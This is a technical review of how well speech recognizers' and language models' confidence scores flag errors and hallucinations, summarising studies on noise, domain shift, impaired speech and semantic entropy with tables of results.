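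The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) is calculated with correct tokens as the positive cases. Normalized cross-entropy (NCE) is 1 for perfect scores and 0 if every token gets a score equal to the average accuracy. A negative NCE means the scores are worse than giving every token that average.

| Training | WER, clear / harder | AUPR, clear / harder | NCE, clear / harder |
|---|---|---|---|
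| All five techniques | 7.5% / 21.6% | 97.6% / 91.2% | −0.20 / 0.13 |
| No dropout | 7.8% / 22.0% | 97.7% / 91.6% | −0.20 / 0.13 |
| No averaging of weights over time | 8.2% / 24.8% | 97.4% / 90.3% | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| No label smoothing | 10.6% / 24.6% | 98.5% / 95.0% | 0.11 / −0.13 |
| No noise added to weights | 12.9% / 25.8% | 97.8% / 92.5% | −0.46 / −0.01 |
| No masking or warping of the audio | 10.8% / 34.3% | 95.2% / 91.1% | 0.01 / 0.16 |

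Every technique lowered the WER, but label smoothing made it harder to tell correct tokens from wrong ones. Without label smoothing, the AUPR rose even though the recognizer made more mistakes, which would have lowered the AUPR of a detector that guessed at random. The extra mistakes may have been easy to detect, a problem that Jaeger and colleagues warned about in comparisons between different classifiers.

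Label smoothing probably also explains the pattern in the NCE, because it lowers confidence, which suits harder data better, as it did for RoBERTa on HellaSWAG. Li and colleagues set smoothing to 0.2, which trains the model to give the correct token a probability of about 0.8. That is too low for clear recordings, where more than 90% of the words are correct, but about right for the harder set.

Adding a language model trained on text can also worsen calibration. On clear recordings, it lowered the WER from 7.5% to 6.8%, but the NCE of the word scores fell from 0.27 to 0.10, even after rescaling on held-out data. The AUPR stayed at 98.1%. The language model influences which words the recognizer outputs, so the recognizer's own softmax reflects only part of how they were chosen.

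### Entropy and temperature

Softmax confidence uses only the probability of the chosen token, whereas entropy uses the whole distribution. Suppose the chosen token has a probability of 0.6. The softmax confidence is 0.6 however the remaining probability is distributed, but the entropy is 0.67 if a single alternative has the remaining 0.4 and 2.15 if 40 alternatives have 0.01 each.

Oneață and colleagues tested both scores on recordings of TED talks, using a recognizer trained on audiobooks. They also tried temperature scaling and averaging over 64 dropout runs. The table gives the AUROC for separating right words from wrong ones. "Worst token" means the lowest log-probability or the highest entropy in the word.

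| Word score | Unchanged | With temperature | With dropout | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, sum | 80.0% | 81.1% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Log-probability, worst token | 80.6% | 80.7% | 83.8% | 83.9% |
| Log-probability, mean | 80.3% | 80.7% | 83.7% | 84.1% |
| Entropy, sum | 77.6% | 83.5% | 79.5% | 85.5% |
| Entropy, worst token | 79.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| Entropy, mean | 78.3% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 85.2% |

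Entropy was a worse score than log-probability without temperature scaling but a better one with it, and summed entropy improved by almost six points. Changing the temperature alters how much the many improbable tokens contribute to the entropy, so it can considerably change how words rank by confidence. Oneață and colleagues recommend entropy with temperature scaling as a strong baseline.

But they chose the temperature to predict which words were right in other, labelled TED talks. Temperature scaling therefore had an advantage over the unchanged scores, which used no TED transcripts. The gain may be smaller when an engineer has no labelled recordings of the kind the recognizer will receive.

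### Nine systems on ordinary recordings

Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025), in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, tested confidence scores that users actually receive. They ran nine recognition systems on 90 three-minute English recordings and aligned the 810 transcripts with the correct text. This gave 394,348 word pairs, including 7,489 deletions. Deletions had no scores, so the test of error detection could not include them. Based on the average word error rate of 11%, they were roughly one in six errors.

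For each transcript, they chose the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall.

| System | WER | Mean confidence | Mean best threshold | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 87% |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 78% |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 86% |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 68% |
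| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 84% |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 87% |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 80% |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 69% |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 83% |

Wrong words are rare, so even a detector with an AUROC of 87% and a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose 80 words in a 1,000-word transcript are wrong. With Amazon's precision and recall, the detector catches 45 of them and also flags about 42 right words. Those 42 are less than 5% of the right words but nearly half of all the words flagged.

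These figures are also optimistic, because finding the best threshold for a transcript requires knowing which of its words are wrong. The best threshold varied between systems, from an average of 0.55 for AssemblyAI to 0.94 for Google. It also varied between transcripts from the same system, with a standard deviation of 0.22 for Whisper.

The scores were more useful for comparing whole transcripts. For every system, transcripts with higher average confidence tended to have lower word error rates, with rank correlations from −0.42 to −0.88. Averaging over several hundred words evens out much of the error in the individual scores.

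Vendors' confidence scores aren't necessarily raw softmax probabilities, and Kuhn and colleagues note that end-to-end systems use different methods. At Google, Qiu and colleagues trained an estimator on features of the audio, the token probabilities and up to eight candidate transcripts. On voice searches, its AUROC for detecting word errors was 94.1%, compared with 87.3% for plain softmax confidence. Oneață and colleagues cite similar research on Amazon's Alexa. Such papers don't establish which method a company's transcription service uses. Google's service had an AUROC of only 68% in the test by Kuhn and colleagues, but the recordings were also very different from voice searches.

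Kuhn and colleagues then asked 36 native German speakers to correct Whisper transcripts while listening to the recordings. Each person worked on one transcript without highlighting, one with about 4% of the words underlined as doubtful, and one with 13% to 21% underlined. They removed 47% of the WER without highlighting, 48% with the lighter underlining and 45% with the heavier, and the differences were not statistically significant. With 4% underlined, people were more likely to change the underlined words than the others, so the marks did attract attention. Of the 16 people who commented on the highlighting, 10 found it irritating.

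The participants had to edit in real time and could not replay the audio, so they may have lacked time to act on the warnings. Kuhn and colleagues expect the highlighting to be ineffective even when editors have more time, but they did not test this.

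## Which changes in the audio make recognition errors hard to flag?

Recordings without speech seem to cause the errors that are hardest to flag, because a recognizer can output a fluent sentence for silence or music, and most of the words in it are easy to predict from the ones before. Background noise and unfamiliar kinds of recording also cause many more mistakes, but softmax confidence separates right words from wrong ones almost as well as it does on clear speech. That separation is mediocre even on clear speech, so many errors still go unflagged, and in very heavy noise calibration fails too.

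### Background noise

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the power of the speech with that of the background noise, in decibels (dB). At 0 dB they are equal. At +10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −18 dB the noise has about 63 times the power of the speech.

In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested a medium-sized, English-only version of Whisper on 400 sentences, mixing each with noise at 29 levels from +10 to −18 dB. The noise had the frequency balance and rhythm of speech but contained no words. They called a token overconfident if it was wrong but had a softmax confidence of at least 0.7. The table gives the ECE and the share of all tokens that were overconfident, before and after a correction they designed.

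| Noise level | ECE | Overconfident tokens | ECE, corrected | Overconfident tokens, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 to +10 dB | 4.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% | 3.9% |
| 0 to +5 dB | 3.6% | 5.0% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| −5 to 0 dB | 3.8% | 5.1% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| −10 to −5 dB | 5.7% | 8.1% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| −15 to −10 dB | 11.2% | 12.7% | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| −18 to −15 dB | 24.0% | 22.4% | 13.5% | 10.2% |

The WER began to climb quickly below 0 dB, but calibration held until somewhere between −5 and −10 dB. Between 0 and −5 dB, average confidence was still within four points of accuracy, so the two must have fallen together. In the heaviest noise, confidence no longer fell far enough to match accuracy, and more than a fifth of all tokens were wrong but had high confidence.

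The ranking was poor even in the mildest noise, where the EER for separating right tokens from wrong ones was about 25%. In heavy noise, between −18 and −5 dB, it was 28.8%. Suppose that 10% of tokens are wrong in mild noise and 50% in heavy noise. With thresholds set at the EER, 3.6% of the accepted tokens would be wrong in mild noise and 28.8% in heavy noise. If the EER had stayed at 25%, the second figure would still be 25%, so most of the increase in this example comes from the larger number of errors and only a little from the worse ranking.

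Part of that initial 25% may come from how Huo and colleagues counted errors. They compared tokens rather than words, so a correct word could count as wrong if Whisper split it into different tokens from those in the reference. This would matter most in mild noise, where real errors are rare.

The researchers also removed obvious hallucinations before measuring confidence, identifying them by signs such as a low average log-probability or a high estimated probability that the audio contained no speech. This could bias the results in either direction, because it removes errors that low confidence would have caught as well as any high-confidence hallucinations identified by the other signs.

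The correction applies temperature scaling only to tokens that a small network predicts are overconfident. The network's inputs are the token, its softmax probabilities, its largest logits and a summary of the first three seconds of audio. Another network then sets a temperature above 1 for each of those tokens, so the correction can lower confidence but never raise it.

Between −18 and −5 dB, this cut the ECE from 8.6% to 3.6% and the share of overconfident tokens from 11.1% to 6.6%, but the EER only fell from 28.8% to 27.8%. Confidence had dropped below 0.7 for many wrong tokens, but it had presumably dropped for correct ones too. The network that detects overconfident tokens found about 70% of them, but only about 30% of the tokens it flagged were overconfident.

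A simpler correction, with one temperature for each noise level, left the ECE at 8.2% but lowered the EER slightly further, to 27.4%.

In moderate noise, between −5 and 0 dB, the selective correction doubled the ECE from 3.8% to 7.6%, probably because Huo and colleagues had trained it only on noise of −5 dB or heavier, and it lowered the confidence of tokens that needed no correction. Giving the networks the true noise level helped only slightly and inconsistently.

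### From audiobooks to telephone calls

A recording can be clear and still differ from the training data in vocabulary, speaking style or microphone. In *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a recognizer on audiobooks, first on 57,700 hours without transcripts and then on 100 hours with them. They tested it on other audiobooks, TED talks and telephone calls. Speakers in the talks are more casual than audiobook narrators but mostly well prepared, while the calls are spontaneous and cover a narrower range of frequencies.

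| Recordings | WER | EER, words | Utterances without errors | AUPR, utterances | EER, utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear audiobooks | 2.7% | 21.6% | 68.6% | 77.6% | 42.0% |
| Harder audiobooks | 4.9% | 19.9% | 54.8% | 67.8% | 38.6% |
| TED talks | 9.4% | 24.1% | 27.9% | 33.6% | 47.7% |
| Telephone calls | 28.3% | 20.2% | 17.3% | 34.9% | 36.6% |

For single words, the equal error rate of softmax confidence stayed between 20% and 24% while the word error rate rose tenfold. Confidence therefore separated correct words from errors about as well in phone calls as in audiobooks.

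This has different consequences for the flagged and the unflagged words. The counts here are for 1,000 words from each source and treat the WER as the share of words that are wrong, which is slightly too high because the WER includes deletions. On clear audiobooks, a threshold at the EER flags about 231 words, of which only 21 are wrong, and misses six errors among the other 769. On calls, it flags about 370 words, of which 226 are wrong, and misses 57 errors among the other 630. Someone checking the flagged words would therefore waste much less time on the calls, but 9% of the unchecked words would be wrong, compared with 0.8% on the audiobooks.

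This assumes a separate threshold for each source. Li and colleagues do not report how well one chosen on audiobooks would work on calls.

For whole utterances, AUPR fell from 77.6% on clear audiobooks to 33.6% on talks and 34.9% on calls, partly because correct utterances, the positive cases here, were much rarer in the talks and calls. Guessing would score 68.6%, 27.9% and 17.3% on these sets, so softmax confidence beat it by 9 points on clear audiobooks, 6 on talks and 18 on calls. The EERs rank the three sets in the same order. Confidence was nearly useless for picking out correct utterances in the talks, but it did better on the calls than on the audiobooks, even though the calls are further from the training data.

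One possible reason is that phone calls contain many short replies, such as "yeah" or "right". A recognizer may transcribe these correctly and confidently, while a long utterance almost always contains a mistake. This is a guess, because Li and colleagues did not compare utterances of similar length.

Utterances are harder to judge than words, even on familiar recordings, because one wrong word makes the whole utterance count as wrong. Suppose an utterance's score is the average confidence of its words. If 19 correct words have a confidence of 0.98 and one wrong word has 0.40, the average is 0.95, so the utterance would rank above one with 20 correct words at 0.94 each.

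Engineers who use a recognizer's most confident transcripts as extra training data would still train the next recognizer on many errors. Among the 200 talk utterances with the highest softmax confidence, 48.5% contained at least one error. For calls, the share was 57.5%. These shares are lower than the overall ones, which were 72.1% for talks and 82.7% for calls.

Li and colleagues then trained two confidence estimators, one for words and one for whole utterances, without changing the recognizer. The estimators used the decoder's internal state, a summary of the audio it was attending to, and the full set of softmax probabilities. They trained both estimators on the same 100 hours of audiobooks, with parts of the audio masked so that the recognizer made more mistakes.

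| Recordings | EER, words: softmax / estimator | EER, utterances: softmax / estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Clear audiobooks | 21.6% / 16.4% | 42.0% / 21.5% |
| Harder audiobooks | 19.9% / 15.4% | 38.6% / 18.4% |
| TED talks | 24.1% / 18.3% | 47.7% / 23.2% |
| Telephone calls | 20.2% / 18.6% | 36.6% / 28.4% |

The estimators kept their advantage on the talks, where the word EER fell by about a quarter and the utterance EER by about half, as on the audiobooks. They lost much of it on the calls, where the word EER fell by only 8% and the utterance EER by 23%.

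Adding text and untranscribed recordings of the new kind improved the estimators. The recognizer transcribed each recording twice, once normally and once after the audio was distorted. Where the two transcripts differed, the estimator learned to treat the distorted audio's transcript as wrong. Li and colleagues also gave the estimator the predictions of a language model trained on text in the new style. Together, the two additions lowered the word EER on calls from 18.6% to 14.8% and the utterance EER from 28.4% to 22.8%. Among the 200 call utterances with the highest confidence scores, the share with errors fell to 17.0%. This worked even though the method treats the normal transcripts as correct and the recognizer gets more than a quarter of the words in such calls wrong.

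A recognizer can improve without its errors becoming easier to find. When Li and colleagues added untranscribed calls to the recognizer's pretraining, its WER on calls fell from 28.3% to 24.2%, but the word EER of the estimator trained only on audiobooks rose slightly, from 18.6% to 19.0%.

The calibration results reveal little about raw softmax confidence because all the scores were first adjusted on transcribed development recordings. Even after this adjustment, the expected calibration error (ECE) of softmax confidence was about 6% on both talks and calls, compared with 1.9% on talks and 0.8% on calls for the improved estimator.

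### Unfamiliar speakers and languages

Few studies measure both confidence and errors when the speakers, rather than the recording conditions, differ from the training data. Average confidence can be almost the same for speakers whose speech is clinically different. *Phonological Subspace Collapse Is Aetiology-Specific and Cross-Lingually Stable* (2026) calculated the average frame confidence of CTC recognizers for 3,229 speakers in 12 languages. The average was 0.920 for people without a speech disorder, 0.918 for those with a mild one, 0.890 for moderate cases and 0.811 for severe ones. Confidence correlated much more strongly with speaking rate (0.50) than with severity (−0.13).

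If the average includes frames where the blank is the most probable label, those frames may hide part of the drop in confidence, as they would have in the 2016 experiments on noisy speech. The comparison was also with clinical severity rather than transcription errors. If the recognizers made few extra mistakes on mildly impaired speech, their high confidence was justified.

Confidence seems to carry some information about recognition errors in impaired speech. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two versions of a language model to correct transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease. One version received only the transcript, and the other also received a confidence score beside each word, calculated from the entropy of the recognizer's softmax probabilities. They tested both versions on other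 speakers, including people with cerebral palsy or ALS, a disease that damages the nerves controlling movement.

| Test recordings | WER, uncorrected | Corrected without scores | Corrected with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's, shared material | 15.6% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Parkinson's, individual commands and spontaneous speech | 9.9% | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Cerebral palsy and ALS | 10.8% | 20.0% | 10.6% |

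Without the scores, the language model nearly doubled the WER for the people with cerebral palsy or ALS, because it changed many words that were right. With the scores, it kept most of these words and lowered the WER by 0.2 or 0.4 points compared with the uncorrected transcripts. The scores must therefore have helped it distinguish right words from wrong ones, but such a small improvement isn't strong evidence that they rank words well. The language model did slightly better without the scores on the shared sentences, which resembled its training material.

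Hernandez and colleagues also tried correcting a transcript only if at least one word's confidence was below a threshold. The best threshold was 90% for the shared material, 50% for the individual material and 60% for the people with cerebral palsy or ALS, so a threshold chosen on one group of speakers would not have been the best for another. In one transcript, the recognizer wrote "trained" instead of "trading" with a confidence of 0.96, which was higher than the 0.91 it gave the correct word "cub" in another.

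Children's speech causes many recognition errors, but the evidence about its effect on confidence is weaker. *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech* (Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a large version of Whisper on Dutch children aged 7 to 11. Whisper made at least one error in 56.2% of utterances read aloud and 52.6% of those from conversations. For English-speaking children, the figures were 29.4% and 32.0%.

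Lathouwers and colleagues suspected, based on earlier research, that confidence would be unreliable on children's speech this noisy and ambiguous, but they did not test it. For read speech, they instead kept a transcript only if two versions of Whisper agreed on it and it matched the text the child was supposed to read. This kept 26.6% of the Dutch read utterances, and only 1.7% of the kept transcripts had errors. The filter also rejects correct transcripts whenever the child misreads the text.

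*Beyond WER* found that in languages with little training data, Whisper is less confident, its probabilities are more spread out, and the correct token tends to rank lower among its guesses. Its WER is also higher in these languages, so lower confidence is appropriate, but the averages don't show whether confidence falls far enough. They do suggest a problem with false alarms, because correct tokens that beam search picks from lower ranks always have low scores. A threshold chosen on English would probably flag many of them.

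*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) found that confidence scores also varied with the speaker's emotion, the length of the utterance and the choice of recognizer. For one recognizer, calibration reduced overconfidence but narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong words, though the scores may still rank right words above wrong ones just as well.

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) measured errors on accented speech but not confidence. On English in many accents, the WER was 3.4% for Whisper large-v3 and 54.7% for Whisper tiny, the smallest version. The same accents were therefore a mild shift for large-v3 but a severe one for tiny. About half of Whisper tiny's transcripts also contained hallucinations, meaning fluent text with no basis in the audio.

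### Text with no basis in the audio

Some recognition errors still sound like the speech, such as "great ape" for "grey tape", but hallucinations don't. For example, when someone said "ripped ocean jumper" in a recording made in a home, Whisper large-v3 wrote "Thank you."

To measure how often this happens, Atwany and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare the recognizer's output with the correct text and label the output as containing a hallucination, another kind of error or no error. Its labels matched a human judge's in 60% of cases, while two human judges agreed with each other in 71%, so the exact rates are uncertain. The table gives the results for Whisper large-v3.

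| Recordings | WER | Transcripts with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Audiobooks with noise | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| English in many accents | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Medical consultations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| US Supreme Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Speech in homes | 32.4% | 15.8% |
| Air traffic control | 65.3% | 17.6% |
| Speech with adversarial noise | 33.3% | 49.8% |

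Researchers design adversarial noise to make a recognizer fail. The word error rate (WER) overstates recognition errors on air traffic control speech because it counts "23" as an error when the reference has "two three".

Hallucinations generally became more common as the recordings became less like audiobooks. Atwany and colleagues used a network's internal representations to measure the distance between each collection and the audiobooks, and found that this distance had a correlation of 0.91 with the increase in the hallucination rate. The WER also rose with distance, but it predicts the hallucination rate poorly. The medical consultations and the court hearings had almost the same WER, yet hallucinations were more than three times as common in the hearings.

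Recognizers without a text-writing decoder had fewer hallucinations relative to their other errors. On interviews, one such recognizer, HuBERT, had a higher word error rate than Whisper large-v3 (21.3% vs. 15.5%) but hallucinated in fewer transcripts (2.4% vs. 7.9%). This would make sense if hallucinations arise mainly because a decoder continues its own earlier text. But with adversarial noise, all of HuBERT's transcripts counted as hallucinations.

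The problem is most obvious when a recording contains no speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran Whisper large-v3 on 1,810 such clips. The model output words for 61.9% of the quiet-room clips, 97.0% of the music clips and 89.9% of the clips with other sounds. If a lone full stop also counts as output, the figure is 100% for all three groups.

Other studies report lower rates, such as the 40.3% that *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) for the same version of Whisper. The sounds differed, and the software settings probably did too. Zolkepli always took the most probable token and turned off Whisper's fallback, which retries with more randomness when the output has low confidence. These settings are realistic because vLLM,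 a popular program for running models, lacks Whisper's thresholds for low average log-probability, repetitive text and probable silence. The confidence score may therefore be available in principle but not affect the transcripts users receive.

Newer recognizers also produce text from noise, though perhaps less often. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files in the study's own noise collection, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%.

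The correct transcript of a clip without speech is empty, so every word the recognizer outputs is an error. A set of such clips therefore contains no correct words that confidence could rank above the wrong ones, and a calibrated recognizer would give every word a confidence near zero. Detecting that the input is unfamiliar is enough to find the errors, as it is when a request fits none of a virtual assistant's intents. A program that detects whether anyone is speaking can do this without using the transcript.

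Errors are harder to flag in recordings that mix speech with pauses or other sounds, because a detector has to find the invented words without throwing away the real ones beside them. According to Zolkepli, a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection for research on aphasia, a language disorder that can follow a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and these transcripts were more common for speakers who paused longer. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* added sounds before and after recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly, because this often made it hallucinate.

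### Does confidence fall when a recognizer invents text?

The evidence suggests that confidence usually falls somewhat when a recognizer invents text, but the drop may affect only a few tokens, and low confidence has many other causes.

Zolkepli argues that when the audio gives Whisper's decoder little information, the decoder falls back on text patterns learned in training. Many of its common hallucinations are phrases from video subtitles, such as "thank you for watching". Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this explanation in *Calm-Whisper*. They switched off the decoder's self-attention heads, the parts that combine information from the text written so far. Only 3 of the 20 heads accounted for more than 75% of the hallucinations on a collection of city sounds.

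Suppose, for example, that 40% of the silent clips in the training data had the subtitle "thank you for watching". On a new silent clip, a well-trained decoder might give "thank" a probability of 0.40, then "you" 0.98, "for" 0.95 and "watching" 0.99. The average is 0.83, which would look acceptable for a real sentence, and only the first word has a low probability. Even if these probabilities are well calibrated as predictions of the subtitles in the training data, they are badly calibrated as estimates of the chance that someone said the words.

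If real hallucinations follow this pattern, a detector should look for sudden changes in confidence. In *Detecting Whisper Hallucinations with Local Confidence Contrasts*, Corpataux, Scius-Bertrand and Wolf (2026) propose the local confidence drop, which measures these dips between neighbouring tokens. They combined it with other features in a random forest and tested the classifier on FLEURS, a multilingual collection of read sentences. The classifier consistently beat their baseline, with an average precision of 0.64. Like an AUPR, that figure is hard to judge without knowing how common the hallucinations were. The improvement over the baseline is better evidence that the position of a drop adds information beyond the confidence level.

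*Residual Stream Contrast* notes that Whisper can write text that is plausible even without the audio. The paper's detector runs the decoder on the same transcript twice, once with the real audio and once with empty audio, and measures how much the decoder's internal activity changes. If the words were invented, removing the audio should make little difference.

Ordinary confidence detects hallucinations better than this reasoning suggests. On 1,663 examples, the new detector's AUROC was only 5.1 points higher than that of the average log-probability. On a smaller set of 325, the new detector's AUROC was 94.8%. If it did about as well on the larger set, the average log-probability had an AUROC of about 90% there, so confidence must usually have been lower on hallucinations. But when both were set to wrongly flag 5% of the other transcripts, the new detector found 18.6 percentage points more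 of the hallucinations. Some hallucinations therefore had confidence too high for a strict threshold to catch.

Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, got less encouraging results on real telephone meetings. They used 3,611 Whisper large-v3 transcripts of short clips from company earnings calls. Listeners had marked 24% of the transcripts as containing hallucinations. The researchers trained a simple classifier to find these transcripts from Whisper's three built-in warning signs: the average log-probability, the compressibility of the text (high when the text repeats itself), and the estimated probability that nobody is speaking.

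The F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low, was only 23.6%. Flagging every transcript would have done better, with an F1 of 39% if 24% of the test transcripts contained hallucinations, and 26% even if only 15% did. The classifier was therefore useless at its chosen threshold, but it may have ranked the transcripts better than its F1 suggests. A classifier that rarely flags anything gets a low F1 even if it ranks the transcripts well, and Jasiński and colleagues do not report an AUROC, which would measure the ranking, for these three signs.

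Jasiński and colleagues also tried to separate hallucinations from everything else, including words that Whisper had misheard, which is harder than finding errors. Low confidence in a misheard word counted as a false alarm, although it would have been a useful warning to someone looking for any kind of mistake. They conclude that Whisper's signals cannot be used to distinguish hallucinations from the general effects of poor audio. The harder task may explain why average log-probability looks much worse in their study than in *Residual Stream Contrast*, though the two studies also used different recordings and measures.

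Checking outputs against a list of commonly invented phrases has a similar weakness. Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases that Whisper had invented in 100 languages. On real recordings that a speech detector had confirmed contained no speech, 53.6% of Whisper large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on the list. But people sometimes do say phrases like "thanks for watching", and around a fifth of the outputs on clips with speech also matched. On the earnings calls, where somebody was usually speaking, checking for such phrases had an AUROC of only 53.8%.

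The decoder's internal activity contains more information about hallucinations than Whisper's three warning signs do. A classifier that Jasiński and colleagues trained on this activity had an AUROC of 85% to 88% and an F1 of 62% to 66%. Other researchers also train detectors on more than token probabilities. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (2025), Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper itself to score each word. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) uses how a model divides its attention between audio and text.

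Short hallucinations were hard to detect with every method that Jasiński and colleagues compared. Their classifier based on internal activity, another that compared the transcript with the correct text, and a language model all missed the same 12% of the hallucinations, almost all of which were single inserted words such as "was" or "the".

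## Does a language model's probability for its own answer warn of errors?

A language model's probability for its own answer gives only a weak warning of errors, partly because it is the probability of one exact wording. Adding up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning gives a much better warning, but it requires generating the answer many times. This method still misses errors when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A confidence threshold chosen on easy questions can let through several times the intended number of errors on harder ones.

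### One meaning in several wordings

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia, and it can give four replies with these invented probabilities:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.30 |
| Canberra | 0.28 |
| It's Canberra | 0.24 |
| The capital is Canberra | 0.18 |

The most probable single reply is "Sydney", even though the model would name Canberra 70% of the time. The reply "Canberra" has a probability of only 0.28 because two paraphrases share the rest of that answer's probability, so the low figure is a misleading reason to check it. A classifier with fixed labels does not have this problem, because each answer has only one label.

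Each extra token also lowers an answer's probability, which is the product of its token probabilities. Researchers often correct for length with the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n probabilities. If "The capital is Canberra" has four tokens, its geometric mean is 0.65, while "Sydney", with one token, stays at 0.30. The least probable reply then has more than twice the score of the most probable one. Easily predicted words such as "is" raise the mean without making the answer more likely to be right.

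Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues applied to hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, measures uncertainty after the replies are grouped by meaning. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the wordings or meanings. For the four wordings it is 1.37, close to the maximum for four options, 1.39, so the model looks almost undecided. For the two meanings, with probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, it is 0.61. If the first reply were "Canberra, of course" instead of "Sydney", the entropy over wordings would still be 1.37, but the semantic entropy would be zero because all four replies would have the same meaning.

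Nobody can list every possible wording of an answer, so a program samples several answers and groups them. One common rule groups two answers if a second model classifies each as implying the other. The share of answers in the largest group can serve as a confidence score, called semantic confidence. With 50 samples and a true share of 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The score also depends on the grouping, and will be too low if the second model treats "Canberra" and "Canberra, ACT" as different answers.

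### When the probabilities of meanings are calibrated

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that base models are usually well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, even though they are not explicitly trained on meaning. They ran over 650 tests on models with about 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems, trivia questions from TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose short factual questions were chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models. For each question, they sampled 50 answers. They took the most common meaning as the model's prediction and the share of answers with that meaning as its confidence.

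Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Answering in a sentence instead of a word made little difference, although a sentence allows many more wordings. The results include SimpleQA, which is hard, so low accuracy does not necessarily lead to overconfidence. They measure calibration, not ranking. But well-calibrated confidence that varies between questions must also help to find errors, because answers given 50% confidence are then wrong more often than answers given 90%.

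The proposed explanation begins with the training loss, which is the negative log-probability of the text that actually came next. For a whole answer, this loss has two parts:

−ln p(answer) = −ln p(meaning) − ln p(wording | meaning)

Suppose a model gives its top meaning a probability of 70% on each of a large group of questions, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. If all other meanings are counted together, the first part of the loss averages 0.696. Scaling down every wording of the top meaning so that they total 60%, and scaling up the rest to total 40%, would lower that average to 0.673 and leave the second part unchanged. Training should already have made such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss.

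The improvement is easy only if the network can make it one token at a time. To name Canberra less often, the network has to change the probability of "It's" and "The" as well as "Canberra", so it needs to estimate which answers each opening is likely to lead to. The theory therefore predicts good calibration when the model can estimate, from the question alone, how likely it is to give an answer with each meaning. To test this, the researchers trained a small add-on to Qwen2.5 models of five sizes to predict the distribution of the model's own answers to school mathematics problems. Calibration was better where the add-on predicted that distribution more accurately. The theory includes a full proof of the link between calibration and the loss, but only proofs of weaker results for the claim that training finds every easy improvement.

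The argument also requires the questions to be in-distribution, meaning that they resemble a reasonably large part of the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues expect the argument to fail for TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, though they did not test any models on it. If most of the texts that mention a myth repeat it as fact, a model that has learned the text well will give the myth a high probability. That probability may accurately reflect what people write, just as "thank you for watching" may be an accurate guess at the subtitle of a silent clip, but it is a poor estimate of whether the myth is true.

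These results differ greatly from those for image classifiers, some of which are severely overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when engineers stop training. Engineers training classifiers care most about accuracy and often continue after the loss on new data has started to rise, while those training language models watch that loss closely and stop before it rises. This explanation fits the earlier finding that a language model fine-tuned on science questions became overconfident mostly late in its training.

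### What further training does

Most people use models that companies have trained further to follow instructions. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this further training and considerably less so afterwards.

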